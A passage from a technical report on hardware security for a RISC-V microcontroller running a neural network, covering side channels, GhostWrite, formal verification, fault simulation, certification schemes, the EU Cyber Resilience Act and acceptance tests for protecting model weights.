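| CycleDrift | How many instructions the core has completed, including the operating system's | Showed whether a file existed in a folder that the program could not read |

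In the CycleDrift example on the C906, trying to open a missing file took 3,647 instructions, and trying to open an existing one took 4,491. The program read both counts from a counter that RISC-V provides for measuring performance.

Gerlach and colleagues did not attack a neural network. An ordinary network reads all its weights in the same order for every picture, so cache attacks should reveal the sizes of its layers more easily than the values of its weights. Code that skips zeros to save time is riskier because its timing shows where the zeros are. Batina and colleagues mention an earlier attack on an accelerator that exploited this.

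In *Assessing Security RISC*, Khan, Mushtaq and colleagues studied Flush+Fault in a simulator in 2025. Their attack reached an F-score of 0.87, where 1 would mean no errors. They recommend letting only privileged software use fence.i, the instruction that empties the instruction cache. This would block the attack from using an instruction it needs, but programs that generate code while running would then have to call the operating system to empty the cache.

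They also report that instruction-cache misses rose from 280 to 643 during the attack. This rise is not a good alarm signal, because misses per instruction fell. The simulation ran about 141 million instructions with the attack and 113,000 without it.

### GhostWrite and speculative execution

GhostWrite is a design bug in the T-Head C910 and C920 cores, rather than a side channel. Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues found in *RISCover* that an unprivileged program could use it to write chosen bytes anywhere in physical memory. They used it to read and change arbitrary memory, including machine-mode code. An enclave on such a chip offers little protection, because an attacker can rewrite the security monitor and so control the rules that isolate the enclave.

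Michely (2024) explains in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* that GhostWrite's writes bypass virtual memory and the caches, and that the only remedy is to turn off the vector extension, as Linux does from version 6.14. Losing the extension is a serious drawback for a device that runs neural networks, because vector instructions process many weights at once. Unlike many Intel and AMD processors, these RISC-V cores cannot receive corrections to their internal instruction code.

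T-Head had published source code for the C910, but Thomas and colleagues found that the manufactured chip differed from it. Reviewing published source code therefore does not prove that a chip is free of such bugs.

Speculative execution creates a different problem. A fast core guesses which way a branch will go and runs the instructions on that path early. If the guess was wrong, the core discards the results, but the cache may still contain data that those instructions loaded. Attacks such as Spectre use this leftover data to read memory that the program is not allowed to access.

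Gerlach and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the RISC-V processors then available did not execute speculatively in this way. Buyers should not rely on that statement for newer, faster cores. *Phantom Trails* (2025) describes a way to search processor designs for such leaks before manufacture and tests it on BOOM, an open-source RISC-V core. In their 2026 talk *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, Thomas and Gerlach criticised vendors for leaving precise timers open to every program and omitting features that limit speculation.

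### Which defences a microcontroller needs

Large processors need defences against software that shares their caches and branch predictors. The example controller doesn't need several of these defences because it has one core, no data cache and no speculative execution.

| Defence | What it does | Larger core | Example controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache partitioning | Gives each program its own part of the cache | Yes, if untrusted programs run on it | No |
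| Flushing at task switches | Clears caches and branch predictions | Yes | Only if it has an instruction cache |
| Limits on speculation | Stops early execution from touching secrets | Yes | No |
| Restricted counters | Hides precise timing from user programs | Yes | Yes |
| Data-independent timing | Makes instructions take equally long for all values | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffling or masking | Weakens the link between emissions and weights | If attackers can reach it | Yes, in a vehicle |

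According to Gerlach and colleagues, several of the hardware defences cost little or no speed, yet neither chip they tested included any.

Data-independent timing matters even without a cache, because some multipliers finish early when an operand is zero or small. Ibex has a setting that prevents these timing differences. Zkt, a standard RISC-V extension, guarantees constant timing for common arithmetic instructions, including multiplication, so a buyer can ask for Zkt support.

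On an existing chip, the firmware can block user-mode access to the cycle and instruction counters at start-up. Developers can write ReLU without branches, so that positive and negative numbers take the same time. The firmware can also release every label a fixed time after the picture arrives, for example 22 milliseconds if inference never takes longer than 20, so that the delay reveals nothing to a hijacked communications task.

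None of this hides the emissions. Batina and colleagues suggest shuffling the multiplications within a layer for each picture, which software can do on any chip with a good source of random numbers. Starting each sum at a random position adds even less overhead, but a 64-step loop then has only 64 possible orders, and an attacker may be able to recognise which one the core used. Also shuffling within blocks, as PermuteV does in hardware, makes this harder but takes extra instructions in software. The owner should measure the slowdown on the real network, starting with the first layer, because an attacker needs that layer's weights to work out the inputs to the next.

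## Testing and certifying the protection

A data sheet can list secure boot, PMP and lockstep even if one of them has a bug or ships switched off. Before approving the example controller, a reviewer should ask for five kinds of evidence. The table starts with evidence that costs little, because it may rule out a chip before anyone pays a laboratory.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
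|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests | The chip follows the specification in the cases tested | Other cases, leaks and faults |
| Proofs about the hardware design | A property holds for every program, under stated assumptions | Whether the product meets those assumptions |
| Simulated faults | Which errors would help an attacker | How easily an attacker can cause them |
| Laboratory tests on the chip | How the manufactured part responds to particular attacks | Attacks that nobody tried |
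| An argument joining security to safety | The machine stays safe when a protection triggers or fails | Anything the other evidence does not support |

### Conformance with the specification

RISC-V International provides architectural tests to check that a core behaves as the specification requires. Baum and Dockser call the suite "a minimal filter" in *Architectural Compatibility Test*, and RISC-V International warns that a design may pass without complying with the architecture.

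Functional tests also miss leaks. In *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking*, Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues (2018) made two deliberately weakened versions of RocketChip, an open-source RISC-V design. The flaws let a program learn protected data through timing or the cache, but both versions passed all the tests supplied with the RISC-V framework.

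A compatibility certificate may not cover physical memory protection (PMP). Draft certification requirements from RISC-V International (2026) apply to a basic profile, RVI20, which has no control registers with fields restricted to certain legal values. PMP settings are stored in such fields, so an RVI20 certificate would apparently not cover them. The reviewer should ask for separate PMP results from the exact core configuration, including the number of PMP entries and the smallest region they can protect.

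### What proofs about the hardware have covered

Ordinary tests try a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification uses a solver to check every possible input. This matters for PMP because 16 entries contain 640 bits of settings. Together with a 32-bit address, they allow 2⁶⁷² combinations, too many to test one by one.

In *Verifying RISC-V Physical Memory Protection* (2022), Cheang, Rasmussen and colleagues translated the PMP rules in the RISC-V manual into logic and compared them with RocketChip's PMPChecker, the circuit that decides whether to allow each access. A solver confirmed in 41 seconds that the circuit follows the rules for reading, writing and execution. The proof covers only RocketChip's default configuration and basic PMP, not Smepmp, and takes the contents of the PMP registers as given. The researchers did not verify the address-translation hardware, which can keep using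 an old permission, or the software that sets the rules.

Fadiheh and colleagues developed a broader method, unique program execution checking (UPEC), which covers the whole core. A solver compares two copies of a chip that are identical except for one secret value in protected memory, and searches for any user program that makes the copies behave differently. If the difference reaches a register that the program can read, or changes the program's timing, the secret has leaked.

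With the secret only in main memory, the solver took 35 minutes to prove that the secret could not reach any other part of the unmodified RocketChip. With a copy also in the cache, the solver found 20 ways for the secret to affect internal registers. The researchers then took about ten working days to prove that none of these effects reached a program.

UPEC also found a bug in how RocketChip locked TOR rules. The register that holds the start of a locked region stayed writable, so privileged code could move the start without a reset. If it moved the start up to the region's end, the rule would protect nothing. RocketChip's developers have since fixed the bug. It would not have affected the example controller's rules, because they use NAPOT, which stores the start and size in a single register.

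The PMPChecker proof could not have caught this bug because the error was in the circuit that accepted the new address. The checker correctly applied the rule to whatever address the register held. A vendor that says its PMP is "formally verified" should therefore specify whether the proof covers register writes, locking and reset.

UPEC assumes that the cache works correctly and that privileged software never loads the secret on an attacker's behalf. It therefore does not cover attacks in which a hijacked task tricks firmware into copying protected data. It also works on the digital design, so it does not cover power use, emissions or injected faults.

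**Lockstep.** Tollec and colleagues examined whether OpenTitan's lockstep detects every single-bit flip. They divided the chip's registers into groups, with the two cores forming two of them, and proved that an error in one group cannot spread to another without raising an alarm. They call this k-fault-resistant partitioning, where k is the number of faults, here one. If the property holds across one step from any permitted state, it holds for a program of any length. Simulating a program for a fixed number of cycles would not be enough, because an error may stay hidden in a register for much longer.

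The solver took about a day to prove that lockstep detects any single flipped bit in either core or in the comparison circuit. The shared register file failed the same test because, in 172 places, one flipped bit could select the wrong register. Both cores then received the same wrong value, so their outputs matched and triggered no alarm. The researchers added checks on the selection signals, proved that the new version works, and contributed it to OpenTitan.

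The proof applies only when the comparison is switched on, and it does not cover sleep mode or the instruction cache. It covers one temporary bit flip, so it does not rule out an attack that causes two errors or disturbs both cores in the same way.

**CHERI and system software.** Some newer proofs cover hardware capabilities. In *VeriCHERI*, Duque Antón, Jauch and colleagues (2024) verify the circuit design of a CHERI processor. They point out that earlier methods checked an abstract model of the instruction set. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) is more relevant to a small controller because it concerns the CHERIoT version of Ibex. Software proofs may also come to take less work. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents help verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, on RISC-V.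 An owner could reasonably ask for a proof of a security monitor, since a monitor is often shorter than an operating system.

### Simulating faults before the chip exists

A fault simulator runs the product's software on a model of the processor, flips one bit at a chosen moment, and records what happens. Most flips have no effect or crash the program, so choosing them at random wastes a lot of computing time.

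Lentini, Fardo and colleagues (2026), in *InjectV*, use the gem5 processor simulator and choose the changes more carefully. Their tool records a normal run and, optionally, a legitimate run with a different outcome, such as a rejected PIN. It then looks for the point where the two runs diverge, branch instructions, and registers the program is about to use. It also identifies instructions that a few flipped bits would turn into different ones, such as "branch if equal" into "branch if not equal".

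The researchers tested InjectV on VerifyPIN, a set of small PIN-checking programs with increasing amounts of protection:

| | Guided faults | Random faults |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 46,067 | 46,067 |
| Successful attacks | 48 | 2 |

Random injection would need about 24 times as many runs as the guided method to find 48 successful attacks, which is the basis for the reported time saving of 95.8 per cent. At 30 seconds per run on 37 processor cores, the guided runs take about 10 hours and the equivalent random search would take about 10 days. But random injection succeeded only twice, so by chance alone the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 200. The guided method is clearly better, but two successes are too few to support a figure as precise as 95.8 per cent.

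The number of successful attacks was similar across the VerifyPIN versions, including the heavily protected ones. Developers should therefore test each software defence instead of assuming that a second comparison will stop an attack. For the example controller, they could record one boot with a valid signature and one with a forged signature, then use the tool to search for faults that make the forged boot end like the valid one.

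Along with their proof, Tollec and colleagues simulated faults in the 172 weak places while OpenTitan's ROM checked the signature of a forged image. None of the 122,048 faults made the ROM start the image, although 26,810 runs did not finish within the time limit. In 4,084 of 38,912 runs of an ordinary encryption program, however, the same weakness produced the kind of error that known attacks use to recover a key. The severity of a hardware flaw may therefore depend on which program is running.

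### Why the actual chip still needs laboratory tests

InjectV changes bits in registers or memory at exactly the chosen moment. A real disturbance passes through wires and transistors that gem5 does not model, and it may affect many bits or none. Simulation can identify a dangerous fault, but it cannot predict how often an attacker will succeed in causing it. It also cannot check a particular device's settings, such as whether the factory locked the debug port. Earlier attacks gave very different results on different cores running nearly identical firmware, so the laboratory should test the production chip with the production firmware.

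The laboratory should report how many attempts it made and how many succeeded. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 failed attempts, the limit is 0.03 per cent. If the controller allows five attempts, an attacker would then have at most about a 0.15 per cent chance of breaking it. These limits apply only to the kinds of disturbance the laboratory tried. As Tollec and colleagues note, results depend heavily on the equipment and how it is set up.

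The laboratory should first attack a version with the defence switched off. If that attack fails, the equipment may be missing its target. Side-channel tests need the same comparison, and they should also report the number of traces and include a test of the complete network.

### Joining security to safety

If a controller detects an attack during a security test and resets, it has protected the model weights, but the same reset may be dangerous in a moving car. The owner therefore needs a written argument that connects each dangerous outcome to the protections against it, the evidence for those protections and their time limits.

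If the dangerous outcome is a car failing to brake because someone has changed a weight, the argument has to rely on the layer sums, because the block digests are too slow for emergency braking. It also has to show that the car can stop safely if those checks keep failing and the main core becomes unavailable.

Failure rates for random faults do not apply to an attacker who can keep trying. The certification argument should therefore start from the assumption that deliberate faults will happen, and rest on limiting their consequences.

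### What the certification schemes cover

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor defines the "target of evaluation" and its security claims, and a laboratory tests them. SESIP, published by the industry association GlobalPlatform, adapts this approach to chips and software platforms for connected devices.

| Scheme | What it covers | What it does not cover |
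|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Security claims about a defined target | Anything outside the target, often including the application and its model |
| SESIP | Security functions of a chip or platform | Whether the finished product uses those functions correctly |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life | A required technology, or proof that a chip resists a particular attack |
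| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning vehicle electronics | Misclassification by a network that is working as designed |
| ECSS standards | European requirements for space projects, including radiation, software quality and security | A security certificate for the chip |

Vehicle makers need both ISO standards, because a component can be safe against random failures and still be easy to attack. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing has failed. ECSS customers select and adapt the requirements for each mission, so a supplier that claims "ECSS compliance" should list the requirements it met.

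Common Criteria grades resistance to attack from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. CENELEC's draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) targets AVA_VAN.1 or makes no claim on this scale. A second CENELEC draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026), covers levels 2 and 3, for attackers with low but not negligible ability. Secure elements, the specialised chips that store payment or identity credentials, need at least level 4 under the European Commission's definition (2025). A vehicle controller that strangers can attack for months needs more than AVA_VAN.1.

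CEN-CENELEC's *CRA standards unlocked* (2025) warns that a certificate under EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, may cover only part of a product, so buyers should read the target of evaluation before relying on one. Under EUCC rules from the European Commission (2025), changes that do not affect the certified target count as minor. Each retrained model may need a new assessment if the target includes the weights. Excluding the weights keeps the certificate valid through monthly model updates, but the certificate then provides no evidence about the model.

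### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline. The November date comes from the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, and the February date comes from CENELEC's listing for the basic microcontroller standard.

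| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for appointing assessment bodies began to apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers had to start reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 18 November 2026 | First supporting standard published, with general principles only |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Planned rules on when an EUCC certificate counts as evidence of compliance |
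| 11 December 2026 | Member states should have enough assessment bodies |
| 10 February 2027 | Listed publication date for the basic microcontroller standard |
| 30 October 2027 | More standards due |
| 11 December 2027 | The Act applies in full |

A manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. A flaw in boot ROM may have no complete fix, so the manufacturer should prepare other remedies in advance, such as switching signature schemes.

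The European Commission's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) puts microcontrollers with security functions in Class I of "important" products. The guide *EU Cyber Resilience Act 101* explains that Class I products need an outside assessment only if they neither meet the harmonised standards nor have a suitable European certificate. Class II products always need an outside assessment, and the law firm Pillsbury (2025) lists tamper-resistant microcontrollers in this class.

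These classes apply to the chip when a company sells it separately. Building it into another product does not automatically put that product in the same class. The Act also excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation, so car makers must follow that regulation instead. Compliance with the Act does not establish that a classifier is accurate.

### Acceptance tests for the example controller

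The tests below cover this controller's particular firmware, memory layout and model, which no general certificate does. This assumes that the final design includes Smepmp, a bus checker and the run-time checks recommended earlier.

| Claim | Test | Pass criterion | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved firmware starts | Change one bit of the loader; separately, supply signatures with numbers outside the valid range | ROM rejects every image | The altered image runs |
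| The weights match the product | Install a genuinely signed weights file for a different camera | Inference stays off; communications report the fault | The controller starts normally and gives plausible but wrong labels |
| Old models cannot return | Raise the minimum version to 7, then install signed version 6 | Loader rejects version 6, even after a power cut | Version 6 runs and repeats its known mistakes |
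| Communications cannot read the weights | Load from 0x20041234 in the communications task just after a task switch | Load access fault | The task receives a weight |
| Locked rules stay locked | Try to change every locked rule and its address registers from machine mode | All values stay the same until reset | A region moves or shrinks without an alarm |
| DMA cannot read the weights | Use the communications channel to copy 64 KiB from 0x20040000 to 0x80030000 | Checker reports an error; the destination keeps its test pattern | The weights appear at the destination, with no PMP fault |
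| One skipped PMP write exposes no weights or activations | Skip each write in simulation, then attack the real chip | Every read of the weights or arena by the communications task fails | The task keeps running with the old permissions |
| The controller notices a changed weight | Change one weight after start-up, in a test build | Layer check rejects an affected label before use; block check finds the change within 2.1 seconds | Labels change without an alarm |
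| Emissions do not reveal the first layer | Record 10 million traces of the full network, about four days at 30 a second | The agreed attacks recover no first-layer weights | The attacker can calculate the inputs to the second layer |
| Repeated attacks lead to a safe state | Trigger five core alarms, cutting the power after each | Controller stays in its fallback | The count returns to zero and the attacker can continue |
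| The debug port is closed | Connect a probe to a production unit | The probe cannot read memory or control the core | Flash contents appear on the probe's computer |

Each rejection test needs a matching test that should succeed. If the DMA engine cannot copy from a permitted address either, the blocked copy may only mean that somebody programmed the engine incorrectly. The swapped weights must have a valid signature, because otherwise the loader may reject them without checking the device class. Likewise, version 6 must run before the tester changes the minimum version.

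The owner should record the chip revision, fuse settings and firmware digest with every result, and repeat the automated tests after each firmware update. A new machine-learning model needs at least the tests for swapped weights, rollback and changed weights. For a satellite, the team should check the debug lock and fuses on the flight unit, since an engineering model may have different settings. After launch, operators can repeat the first part of the rollback test with little effort by sending an old manifest and confirming that the controller rejects it before accepting any weights.
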